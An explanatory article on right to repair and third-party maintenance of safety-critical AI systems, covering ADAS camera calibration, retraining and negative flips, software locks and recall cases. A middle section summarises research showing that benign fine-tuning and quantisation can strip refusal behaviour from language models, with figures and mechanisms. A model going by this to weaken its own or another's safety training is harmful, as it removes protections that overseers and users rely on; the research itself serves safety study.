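# Right to Repair and Third-Party Maintenance of Safety-Critical AI Systems

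## What servicing a deployed AI system involves

The right to repair is the principle that people who own a product may fix it themselves or choose who fixes it, and that its maker should let them have the parts, tools, manuals and software they need. It has become harder to apply as cars, medical devices, farm machines and robots have come to depend on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Many of these products are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill someone. Their makers often control who may service them, so an independent repairer, one who is neither the maker nor its authorised dealer, may lack the means to do the work. A repairer who has the means may also do it badly without anyone noticing.

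### Replacing a windscreen

In many recent cars, a camera behind the windscreen feeds advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), which sense the road and warn, brake or steer while a person remains the driver. One of these systems, automatic emergency braking, cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by half, according to *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States. When a technician replaces the windscreen, five things must be right before the car goes back on the road.

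- The glass must not block or distort the camera's view. Any competent glass shop can fit a pane, but few can test its optics. In Subaru of America's *Use of Aftermarket Windshield Glass for Subaru Vehicles Equipped with EyeSight* (2020), the company strongly recommends its own glass and points out that it has tested no other with its camera system.
- The bracket must hold the camera at the intended angle. A fitter can inspect it, though not to the accuracy that matters: I-CAR, a training organisation for collision repairers, describes a study in which a bracket one degree out of place delayed a Honda's collision braking.
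- The camera must work and be the right part. A technician can swap it, unless the maker uses parts pairing, software that makes a replacement part work fully only after the maker's system has authorised it.
- Someone must calibrate the camera, that is, measure and correct its position or readings so that the software interprets them properly. General Motors requires this even when a technician merely removes the windscreen and refits it, as I-CAR reports. A dealer can do it, and so can an independent shop with the space, training and equipment.
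- The car and the calibration tool must both run suitable software versions. The maker can confirm this. An outsider often has to take the toolmaker's word.

Subaru sells the glass it recommends, so its advice warrants some caution, but the optical concern is real. In FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech*, an IIHS researcher who had found a slightly misaligned camera on a Honda Civic said such an error can arise at the factory or in a shop and should not lead to a ban on other companies' parts.

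In a British case decided in late 2025, Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5907999*, the software version led to a dispute over a camera calibration. Roof tiles had damaged the windscreen of a car whose maker was no longer in business. The insurer found a garage that replaced the glass and calibrated the camera, and it offered the owner a one-page report as proof. When the owner asked, the supplier of the calibration equipment told him that its machines did not cover his brand of car. The insurer replied that the software number on the report was correct, that the car had since covered 60 miles without trouble, and that no warning light had come on. An investigator accepted this, but the ombudsman did not. She ordered the insurer to send the car to one of two service centres with the right diagnostic software. She found that the insurer had failed to prove the calibration was right, not that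 the calibration was wrong. The absence of a warning light is weak evidence in any case, since the light covers only faults that the car's own software can detect.

British insurers had tried to prevent this kind of argument by setting requirements for the work and its documentation. Thatcham Research's *UK Insurance Industry Requirements* (2020) calls for a competent person to do the work, results within the vehicle maker's technical specification, and an auditable record with a copy for the owner. In the United States, the Auto Glass Safety Council asks companies that distribute calibration equipment to declare that their own equipment performs to carmakers' specifications. CollisionWeek's *Nine ADAS Calibration Tool Companies Submit Declarations* (2024) lists firms that had done so.

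### The layers of a deployed system

The windscreen job involves only some layers of the system. The bottom layer consists of sensors, such as the camera, and actuators, such as the pump that applies the brakes. Each device stores firmware, the software that controls its hardware. The camera's firmware turns light into images and may also hold the calibration values.

A learned model then estimates from the images what is on the road and where. Its behavior is determined by its model weights, which are numbers set by training. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) describes deployment as the point at which developers freeze these weights for use. A model deployed this way does not learn from the car's driving and changes only when somebody installs new weights.

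Ordinary code turns the model's estimates into action. In a much simplified version, it divides the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed to get a time to collision, and brakes when that time falls to a fixed limit. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a limit of 2 seconds, braking starts at a gap of 20 metres. If a badly aimed camera makes every gap seem a quarter longer than it is, the car brakes late, at 16 metres, even though the model's weights and the braking rule are unchanged.

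Some systems add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the system's outputs during operation and blocks or overrides unsafe ones. A monitor might reject a command for full braking when the radar detects nothing ahead. The fixed rules, the monitor and the model together produce the system's safety behaviour, which is what it does to prevent harm, such as braking, stopping, warning, refusing or handing control to a person.

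The last layer is outside the product, on the manufacturer's servers. Most new cars send fault codes and other data over the mobile network, according to *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report for three organisations that campaign for repair rights. *Who Can Fix It?* (Morales, 2025), a competition lawyer's article on how manufacturers can defend their repair policies, says that connected products often need credentials from the manufacturer before anyone can reset or update their software.

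How much of an AI system a repairer can inspect greatly affects what they can establish about it. Chen and Das distinguish a white-box model, whose structure and weights are open to inspection, from a black-box model, which gives a user only its outputs. White-box access lets a repairer debug the whole system, while a tester with black-box access can only feed in inputs and watch for failures. An independent garage normally has, at best, black-box access to a car's braking model.

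### From diagnosis to a new model

Servicing a deployed AI system ranges from reading a fault code to installing a different model. The table orders these tasks by how much they change the system.

| Work | What changes | Example on the car | Repair or modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Nothing | A technician reads a camera fault code | Preparation for either |
| Replace a part | Hardware | New glass, bracket or camera | Repair, if the part meets the maker's specification |
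| Calibrate | Stored values for a sensor's position or readings | A technician re-aims the camera in software | Repair |
| Reinstall the maker's software | Damaged or missing files | A technician reloads the camera module | Repair |
| Patch code | Instructions that a programmer wrote | An outsider alters the braking rule | Usually modification |
| Retrain the model | Some or all of the weights | A developer trains the model further on snowy roads | Disputed |
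| Replace the model | The whole model, perhaps with its inputs and outputs | A developer installs a different detector | Modification, unless it is the maker's own replacement |

Further down the table, it becomes harder to know what else the work has changed. A programmer can read a patch line by line, but retraining may change millions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell the effect by reading them. The table does not rank the work by danger, since a careless calibration can impair emergency braking while a patch to a menu's wording may be harmless.

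Chen and Das, both at IBM Research, propose a similar scale for models alone, from simple patching through module replacement and partial upgrade to a complete rebuild. They take car maintenance as their pattern: an inspector runs a set of tests, fixes what fails, then runs the same tests again. They expect this to recur through a model's life, because a model that someone has fixed can break again later. Theirs is a conceptual proposal, and it assumes an inspector who has the model, or at least data to test it with. (They also speak of calibrating the model itself, a different operation from calibrating a sensor.)

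### Where repair ends

Repair returns a product to the condition and performance its maker specified, while modification gives it a function, limit or behaviour the maker did not specify. The distinction does not depend on quality, since a repair can be done badly and a modification can make a machine safer.

The definition of repair specifies a result and leaves open who does the work and whose parts they use. New York has taken this approach to windscreens. Collision Repair Mag's *Calibrating for ADAS* reports that the governor signed a law on glass repair in December 2025. An amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8824* (2026), requires a shop to recalibrate the driver assistance system to the manufacturer's specifications but lets it use glass, tools and procedures other than the manufacturer's. PRIA's *Clarifies standards for glass repair and calibration of advanced driver assistance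 systems* lists the amendment as signed. *Calibrating for ADAS* reports that Utah and Arizona instead require calibration that meets or exceeds the manufacturer's procedures, which leaves less room for a different method.

A standard of this kind works only if the repairer can obtain the specification and measure the car against it. Thatcham Research's *ADAS Repair Position* (2019) therefore asks vehicle makers to publish calibration procedures and to certify that a successful calibration will leave the system working within specified tolerances.

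Retraining (fine-tuning) is further training that changes an existing model's weights, and it is hard to classify as either repair or modification. For example, a hospital monitor that predicts sepsis may become less accurate after doctors adopt a new treatment, even though nothing in the monitor has worn out. Retraining it is a modification if the maker's specification is the original set of weights, because the monitor still meets that specification. But if the specification is a level of accuracy, the monitor has fallen below it, and retraining to restore that accuracy looks like repair.

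Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes a third view and treats retraining as redesign. This can mean keeping the same type of model and using new data, switching to another type, or changing the task from sorting cases into two classes to sorting them into many. It can affect fairness, how easily an output can be explained, and even the hardware. Ferrario also observes that familiar artefacts have a "normal configuration", an agreed arrangement of parts that serves as a reference for assembly and maintenance, and that AI systems generally lack one. This seems to be the main difficulty for a repairer, because someone who retrains a model has, at most, a list of results to reach, rather than a standard arrangement to restore as a glass fitter does.

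For Ferrario, a redesigned system can still count as the same system if it performs the same function, has the same list of commitments and meets them to a compatible level. His toy example has a single commitment, accuracy of at least 90%. The system scores 1 if it meets this, 0.5 if accuracy is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. If a model's accuracy slips from 92% to 85%, its score drops from 1 to 0.5, and retraining that raises accuracy to 91% restores the score to 1.

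Judged by overall accuracy, the retraining is as good as a repair. But an overall percentage does not show which cases a model gets wrong, and the retrained model may fail on some that the old one handled correctly. These new failures are called negative flips. Adding more specific commitments, such as one covering pedestrians at night, would catch more of them. How far retraining counts as repair therefore depends on how much of the safety behaviour somebody has written down and tested.

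Regulators have their own terms for changes that go beyond servicing. Under US medical device law, remanufacturing is work that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. EU product law uses the term substantial modification for a change large enough to require a new assessment and to give the modifier a manufacturer's duties.

### What owners and makers want

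Owners complain first about price. According to IIHS, a simple windscreen replacement can cost as little as $250, but claims of $1,000 or more are much more common for cars with front crash prevention, and calibration probably accounts for much of the difference. Owners want to shop around, and Wiens and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that Massachusetts dealers charged 36% more than independent shops for the same work. They also want the job done soon and near home, but more than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer. And they want somebody to be able to do the work after the maker has gone, as the British windscreen case shows.

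Wiens and colleagues report that about one repair in five at independent shops needs the manufacturer's software, and that mechanics in their survey spend an estimated 1.25 hours on each of those repairs buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. They estimate that this adds up to 83 million hours a year across the United States, worth about $12 billion. The total is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from a survey by campaigners and values the time at the rates shops charge.

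Morales summarizes four reasons makers give for controlling repair: safety, cybersecurity and privacy, liability for other people's bad work, and the protection of trade secrets and other intellectual property. On safety, she mentions failed sensors in autonomous vehicles and argues that recalls and lawsuits show that the hazards are more than theoretical. She is right about that, but a restriction on independent repairers would need evidence that they cause more of the harm than dealers do, which the recalls and lawsuits don't provide.

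The two sides also disagree about how closed the market is. Opponents of the REPAIR Act, a US congressional bill on access to vehicle repair data, say independents already do 74% of repairs on cars out of warranty, AftermarketInsight reports. Wiens and colleagues found that 88% of the mechanics they surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked software. Both figures can be true, since the first measures completed repairs and the second measures mechanics who turned away at least one. Repairers are also divided over the bill. The Society of Collision Repair Specialists opposes it and says independents already have the information they need.

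The dealers' association NADA warns that a universal channel into millions of vehicles would give attackers a new way in. The Auto Care Association (2026), which represents the independent trade, answers that the bill keeps the security standards manufacturers already use to send data to their dealers. The two disagree partly about what the bill would lead to, which matters because a channel that can send commands to the brakes is much riskier than one that only lets a garage read a fault code.

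Safety is also an argument for openness. An IIHS survey found that about half of owners had trouble with a crash avoidance feature after its repair. IIHS wants makers to simplify and standardise calibration, and it wants an affordable central database of specifications and instructions open to all technicians. These changes would help a technician who has just fitted a windscreen, but not one who has retrained the feature's model, because a calibration procedure cannot establish whether the new weights still make the car brake when it should.

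## How changing a model can remove safety behaviour unnoticed

The weights that help a driving model recognise pedestrians also help it recognise cyclists, signs and empty road. A developer who retrains the model on one of these may therefore change how it handles the others, and may not notice if they check only its overall accuracy. A glass fitter who bends a camera bracket can replace it, but a model has no separate part for recognising pedestrians that could be replaced in the same way.

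### Shared weights and forgetting

To train a model, a developer gives it examples with known answers. After each batch of examples, the training program works out which way to move every weight so that the error shrinks, and moves each one slightly. For a model that sorts images into classes, the quantity it tries to reduce is usually

(1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label and p is the probability the model gives to that label. The penalty for an image is zero when the model is certain of the right answer, and it grows as that probability falls. Because the formula is an average, a kind of scene that is absent from the training data has no influence on it. If wheelchair users appear in 10 images out of 100,000, they supply one term in 10,000, and training can lower the average by improving on common scenes while getting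 worse on those ten.

A toy detector with two weights shows how retraining can remove a safety behaviour. It computes a score of 0.6 × upright shape + 0.6 × movement, and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5. A roadside post, with a shape value of 1 and no movement, scores 0.6 and sets off the brakes. To stop these false alarms, a developer retrains the detector on scenes with posts and people walking, which lowers the first weight to 0.4. The post now scores 0.4, so the car drives on. A person walking, with a shape value of 0.9 and a movement value of 1, scores 0.96 and still stops the car. But a person standing still at the kerb, who used to score 0.54, now scores 0.36, and the detector misses them. Nobody in the new training data was standing still, so no training example penalised this change.

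When later training on other material makes a model lose something it learned earlier, researchers call it forgetting. A real detector has millions of weights and could learn another way to tell posts from people, but only if the training data requires it to. Mixing old examples into the new training data helps, but an independent repairer is unlikely to have the maker's original data.

### Counting what an update breaks

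Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed a measure for this kind of damage: the negative flip rate, the share of all test cases that went from right to wrong. Suppose a developer runs two versions of a braking model on 10,000 pedestrian scenes:

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model detects** | 9,710 | 90 |
| **Old model misses** | 140 | 60 |

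Of 10,000 scenes, the old model missed 200 and the new one missed 150, so accuracy rose from 98% to 98.5%. The new model fixed 140 of the old misses but added 90 of its own, which makes the negative flip rate 0.9%. *Negative flip impact*, a related measure from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), divides this rate by the new model's error rate. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60%, the share of remaining misses that the update introduced.

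The new model makes fewer errors overall, and a negative flip is not in itself a reason to reject an update. Much depends on which scenes flipped. If the 90 new misses are scattered, road users as a whole are slightly safer, but if most of them show people in wheelchairs at dusk, the update has moved the danger onto a group the old model protected. The rate weighs every scene equally, so it would be the same in both cases, and somebody has to look at the 90 scenes. To find them, a tester needs only black-box access to both versions, the 10,000 scenes and the right answers.

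Flips are common even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of a standard set of photographs, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong (the negative flip rate) with no gain in accuracy. Replacing a much older network with a far more accurate one still gave a rate of 3%. These models were trained from scratch, so the figures may overstate the effect of light fine-tuning, which starts from the old weights. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies the measure to a case closer to maintenance, where the new version has trained on more data than the old.

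Some flips are mistakes that the new model makes with high confidence, according to *ELODI* (2022), so a runtime monitor that steps in only when the model is unsure would miss them. An update can also make a model lose its robustness to altered inputs on cases where the old version had it, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats as a second kind of flip.

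Developers can reduce negative flips but have not eliminated them. The best single-model method that Yan and colleagues tested trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. It cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many models cut the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, too many for most products. A cruder method, which only gives extra weight to the examples the old model got right, lowered the rate slightly on one set of images but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. The imitation method needs the old model's numerical outputs, not only its final answers. An outsider may be unable to get these from a locked product, and would then be left with the cruder method.

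### Harmless training that weakens refusals

The largest recorded losses of safety behaviour come from language models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and many businesses then fine-tune them for their own work. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues (2023), among others, for showing that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken this safety training, and that the size of the effect depends on which examples are used. It also cites Betley and colleagues (2025) for evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce misbehaviour well outside that task.

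Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each on general instruction-following examples that contained nothing harmful. They then put harmful requests to the models and had another language model judge which answers were unsafe. To see whether ordinary ability had suffered, they also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. In some runs the fine-tuning could change every weight. In others it used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The results for Llama were:

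| Fine-tuning | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Anyone who checked the exam scores would have noticed a problem with the models in the second and third rows. The score in the third row is close to the 25% expected from guessing, which is severe forgetting. The last row is more troubling for somebody maintaining a product, because the model's unsafe answers rose sevenfold while its exam score fell by only about three points and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, improved from 83.7% to 86.2%. The same treatment raised Qwen's rate of unsafe answers only from 7.3% to 9.1%, so a developer cannot assume that a change that did little harm to one model will be safe for another.

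More safety training beforehand did not reliably protect the model. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on about 10,000 extra examples of refusing, after which it produced no unsafe answers. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples still raised the share of unsafe answers to 59.6%. Screening the fine-tuning data helped only somewhat. When they used one of two ranking methods to pick the 100 examples whose training effect conflicted least with safety, unsafe answers from the original Llama still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

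Their explanation is that the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. The internal signal for refusing survived the fine-tuning, but the signal for complying overtook it near the output. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. They also measured how strongly small changes in the weights affect refusals and answers to science questions. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions. Other researchers locate the weakness elsewhere. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists accounts in which safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, occupies a small fraction of the weights, or weakens when the new data resembles the safety data.

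Guo and colleagues' account implies that the damage should be easy to undo, and in their experiments it was. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 were enough in a model fine-tuned on 5,000. The repair also lowered one Llama version's BoolQ score by more than ten points. Recovery seems less complete when the earlier training was itself harmful. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further harmless training of a model that takes both images and text lowered its misbehaviour score from 95 to 55. This single example shows only that partial recovery can happen.

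All these remedies require knowing which behaviour was lost and having examples of it. Developers can usually meet this requirement for refusals, which they know about and have benchmarks for. But a driving model has many safety behaviours, and it may lose one that nobody has written down.

### Compressing a model for cheaper hardware

A developer may also need to fit an existing model onto a cheaper or older chip. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer binary digits. Going from 16 digits to four cuts the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. If those 16 values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Each error is small, but nearly every weight has one. Because quantisation need not involve new training, it is easy to mistake for a change that leaves the model's behaviour intact.

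*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a compressed language model that still writes well needs a separate safety test. The study compared 45 compressed versions of six models with the least compressed version of each model. In nine of the 45, writing quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The 68-point drop occurred in a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

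Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods that store weights in four bits. Q4_K_M, another format of about the same size, changed refusals by less than three points, though one of its six versions still failed Kadadekar's safety checks. Formats that kept more bits changed refusals just as little, so the number of bits alone does not predict the damage. Earlier studies also found mixed effects. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression sometimes strengthens refusals, and moderate four-bit compression can preserve or even improve a model's trustworthiness.

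Kadadekar also looked for an easy way to identify the dangerous versions. Four measurements of the models' internal workings could not do it. A score based on changes in how the models worded their refusals flagged all nine, along with a tenth that narrowly missed the definition, and put 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the score on those same 45 versions, and it would need tuning again for other models. For now, a developer who compresses a model has to test its safety behaviour directly.

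### From chatbots to brakes

None of these experiments retrained or compressed a braking model, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for one. A language model usually learns to refuse requests late in its training, on top of abilities it already has. By contrast, recognising pedestrians is a detector's main task, and any sensible set of driving data contains many of them. Ordinary retraining would probably preserve that ability in common scenes, and any loss would probably be in rare ones. The photo classifiers that Yan and colleagues studied fit this expectation, since a few per cent of their answers flipped but none of the classifiers failed altogether.

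These results probably apply best to safety behaviours that resemble refusal. For example, a driving system might hand control back to the driver when dirt covers the camera. It rarely needs to do this, and the behaviour conflicts with its main job, which is to keep driving. Retraining data from ordinary journeys would contain few, if any, examples of the behaviour, and a test on ordinary journeys would not detect its loss. The results apply more directly to robots that take instructions through a language model, because refusal is itself a safety behaviour there.

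The size of the loss also depends on which data the developer chooses. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take speech and other sound, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate of unsafe responses from under 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers selected those recordings for their closeness to harmful material, so the result is nearer to a worst case than to what an ordinary repairer would meet. It also shows that the problem extends beyond text.

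### When the rest of the system changes

A model can also lose safety behaviour while its own weights stay the same, because it depends on inputs from other components and they depend on its outputs. Replacing a model can likewise disrupt a component that hasn't changed. Suppose a car brakes when its model is at least 70% confident that it has detected a person. A new model might be right more often but give 65% confidence to scenes that the old one gave 75%. The car would then no longer brake in those scenes until somebody lowered the threshold.

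In 2025, Waymo reported a problem of this kind in its driverless taxis to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the taxis already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some taxis that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing then calculated that they were blocking it and drove past. The feature had not caused this problem with the previous prediction method. A test of the new predictions alone might well have missed the fault, since it arose from combining them with the existing feature. Waymo did not tell the regulator whether a learned model made the predictions.

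Changes to a model's inputs can also affect its behaviour. A vision model is trained on images from particular cameras, so a replacement camera with a different lens or colour response may produce images unlike any in the training data. Chen and Das list measurement-device errors among the ordinary changes that can make a deployed model fail, and they distinguish performance under such unfamiliar conditions from the average performance that developers usually report. Language models can be affected too. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one set-up, refusals of harmful requests fell from 62.8% to 10.9% when a component shortened the text before the model processed it. The models still refused almost no safe requests, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the change.

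In October 2021, a problem with the timing of computation caused a fault in Tesla's cars. On the 23rd, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to drivers in an early-access programme. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,728 cars and traces the fault to a broken link between two computer chips, which could occur when the car woke from a parked mode in which one chip slept. The neural networks that processed video then ran less consistently than they should have. They sometimes calculated a negative speed for other vehicles, and the car could sound a collision warning or brake for no reason. Tesla blamed the link rather than the networks, and its fix restored the link.

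### Updates from the makers themselves

Waymo and Tesla each wrote both the old software and the new. Their cases count against the argument that safety behaviour is secure if outsiders stay away from it, and recall records contain several more such cases.

The most serious of these began with a repair in 2025, when Volvo sent out new software to fix a fault in its rear-view cameras. That July, NHTSA warned owners that cars with the new software could lose all braking while going downhill. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), the brakes could fail after the car had coasted for at least a minute and a half in a mode that slows it through its electric motor, if the driver had not touched the brake pedal. A short test drive on level ground would therefore not have revealed the fault, and drivers got no warning before the brakes failed. Volvo knew of three accidents,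 none with injuries, and recalled 11,469 cars. Its first filing with NHTSA shows that it had released the faulty brake software on 25 April. The first complaint arrived 18 days later, and Volvo's engineers took another 29 days to reproduce the fault.

Even an update to the entertainment system can affect the parts that drive the car. Some plug-in Jeep Wranglers lost power after their owners installed such an update on 10 October 2025, according to WardsAuto. *Important Safety Recall*, the letter to owners from the manufacturer, FCA US, explains that the update could disrupt communication between the car's wireless unit and the processor that controls its hybrid drive, causing that processor to restart on the road. The recall covered 24,238 vehicles, according to KTVU's *Chrysler recalls over 24,000 Jeeps due to possible loss of drive power* (2025).

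In April 2026, a Tesla software release left the rear-view image blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke from sleep. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) lists 218,868 affected cars, all with a computer that Tesla had stopped building into new cars more than two years earlier. Tesla found the fault on an engineering vehicle on 10 April and sent out a correction the next day. Makers may test new software on old hardware less as a model ages, although in this case Tesla still had a suitable car.

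The faults in the Volvo, Jeep and rear-view cases lay in ordinary code and communication between components. These cases are evidence that a maker's own changes can break safety functions, but not that retraining did so. A maker can also decide to accept more risk, which differs from an accidental fault. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes a feature that let cars roll at up to 5.6 miles per hour through junctions where all traffic must stop. Tesla removed the feature by recall in 2022. Better testing would not have prevented the problem, because the software did what Tesla intended.

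Holding back updates is not safe either. In 2025, Rivian recalled up to 24,214 cars because their hands-free driving system could fail to identify the vehicle ahead, and it corrected the fault with an update (NHTSA, 2025). An owner who declined that update to avoid new faults would have left this dangerous one uncorrected.

Manufacturers file these reports about their own products, so the reports don't count faults that outsiders cause. They do show what the makers had available when something went wrong. Tesla stopped the 2021 release within a day, restored older software on some cars and switched off emergency braking on others until a fix was ready. Waymo owns every vehicle it had to fix, and found its fault while investigating a rise in how often its taxis passed stopped school buses. An independent repairer who retrains the model in a handful of machines has no comparable stream of reports.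 A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours of driving would turn up about once a day among 10,000 cars each driven an hour a day, but only about once in three years among ten such cars.

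## Software locks and the law on bypassing them

An independent repairer who has retrained a model still has to install it, and many products do not accept software from outsiders. Some also reject replacement cameras or calibration commands. Manufacturers block this work with several kinds of lock, and in the United States bypassing one can be illegal, even for owners repairing their own machines.

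### What the locks check

Most of these locks rely on code signing, a cryptographic check that the holder of a particular key has approved the software. The maker's computer reduces the software to a number called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret key to make a signature. The product stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them.

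A toy version of RSA, a widely used signing method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the secret key is 7, and a new braking model has the fingerprint 4. The maker raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The car raises 16 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the fingerprint, so the car installs the model. If somebody alters the weights and the fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the car rejects the file. Anyone could work out a secret key this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long.

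Signing stops attackers from loading malicious software, but it also stops a hospital engineer from installing a retrained model, however well they have tested it. A valid signature shows who approved the software, not that the software is safe. Volvo sent out the 2025 brake software itself, so a signature check would not have blocked it.

Secure start-up repeats the check each time the product starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite checks the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. In some products this chain extends to the model's weights. The process catches software altered since installation. Some products also block any version older than the last one they ran, so that an attacker cannot bring back an old security hole. In 2021 Tesla restored older software to cars with a faulty release, which this rule would prevent an outsider from doing.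 The check covers only stored files, so it does not detect a misaligned camera.

A gateway sits between a car's diagnostic socket and its internal network. It may let any tool read fault codes but pass on commands only from tools with accepted credentials. This stops a badly secured plug-in device from sending commands to the brakes. Routine repairs also need commands, such as the one that releases an electronic parking brake, so Wiens and colleagues want carmakers to stop requiring gateways for regular repairs. This may go further than necessary, since a gateway could let any technician release the parking brake of a stationary car and still block riskier commands. Credentials show only that the user has an account, so a technician who has paid for access can still calibrate a camera badly.

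Parts pairing makes stolen and counterfeit parts harder to use, because the product compares a new part's identity with the one it has on record. It can also stop a repairer from reusing a working part out of a scrapped car, as Wiens and colleagues complain. A match is no evidence of the part's condition or fitting, and a genuine camera in a bent bracket would pass. (A related lock stops some surgical instruments after a set number of uses.)

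With server authorisation, the product or the tool must contact the maker's server before the work takes effect. This lets the maker cancel a stolen credential quickly, but the repair then depends on an internet connection and on the maker's consent and survival as a business. Repair laws do not always remove this lock. According to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), a Texas law in force since September 2026 lets manufacturers require remote authorisation before a part or tool works. The server's approval does not mean that anyone at the maker has examined the machine.

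Hospitals have complained about similar locks. Trimedx, which services medical equipment, told the US Copyright Office that locks had kept it from getting the software keys it needed for a repair. It had to accept the manufacturer's service, at what it called inflated cost, or leave the device out of use, according to the investor newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026).

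Makers can restrict repair through licence terms, which deter businesses that fear a lawsuit but do little to stop an attacker. Morales notes that licences and warranties often warn owners that outside repairs may void the warranty, although US federal law limits such clauses. A maker can also refuse to license its diagnostic software, and an appeals court upheld one such refusal in *Data General v. Grumman* (1994). Competition law sets some limits. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that a maker can hold monopoly power over the repair of its products without dominating the market for those products. US regulators have since sued the tractor maker Deere over access to its diagnostic software.

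### The Newag trains

Manufacturers justify software locks as protection against attackers and bad repairs, but a lock could also keep out competitors. Newag, a Polish train manufacturer, has denied for years that it used one for that purpose.

Lower Silesian Railways, an operator in south-west Poland, had 11 of Newag's Impuls trains and used an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), to maintain them. *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes how several trains developed faults that SPS could not explain. SPS turned to Jakub Stępniewicz, Sergiusz Bazański and Michał Kowalczyk from the security research group Dragon Sector. The three studied the software for two months and got the trains running again.

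The researchers reported that the control software contained undocumented conditions for stopping a train. Some depended on where the train had been standing, and the listed places included independent workshops. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, describes another function that was supposed to stop a train after a million kilometres. It adds that other operators of Newag trains reported similar experiences once the case was in the news.

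Newag denies the findings. In a chronology of the dispute, Newag (2025) argued that it is not responsible for anomalies caused by unauthorised interference with the trains' control systems, and that such interference endangers passengers. It also accused the researchers of publicly explaining how to hack controllers that other manufacturers use in their trains.

The first of these arguments is hard to reconcile with *Newag admits*, Woźniak's article for the Polish outlet OKO.press. It reports that Newag has accepted that the researchers did not modify the trains' software. If that is right, the researchers cannot have added the locking conditions, though this alone does not establish who did.

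Poland's national computer security team, CSIRT NASK, judged Dragon Sector's technical reports credible, according to a government reply to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. According to a second reply, SPS complained to the competition authority in about October 2022 and to the security team on 5 December. The team's opinion carries weight because it had no stake in the maintenance contract. But it assessed the reports as technical documents and, unlike a court, did not hear both parties.

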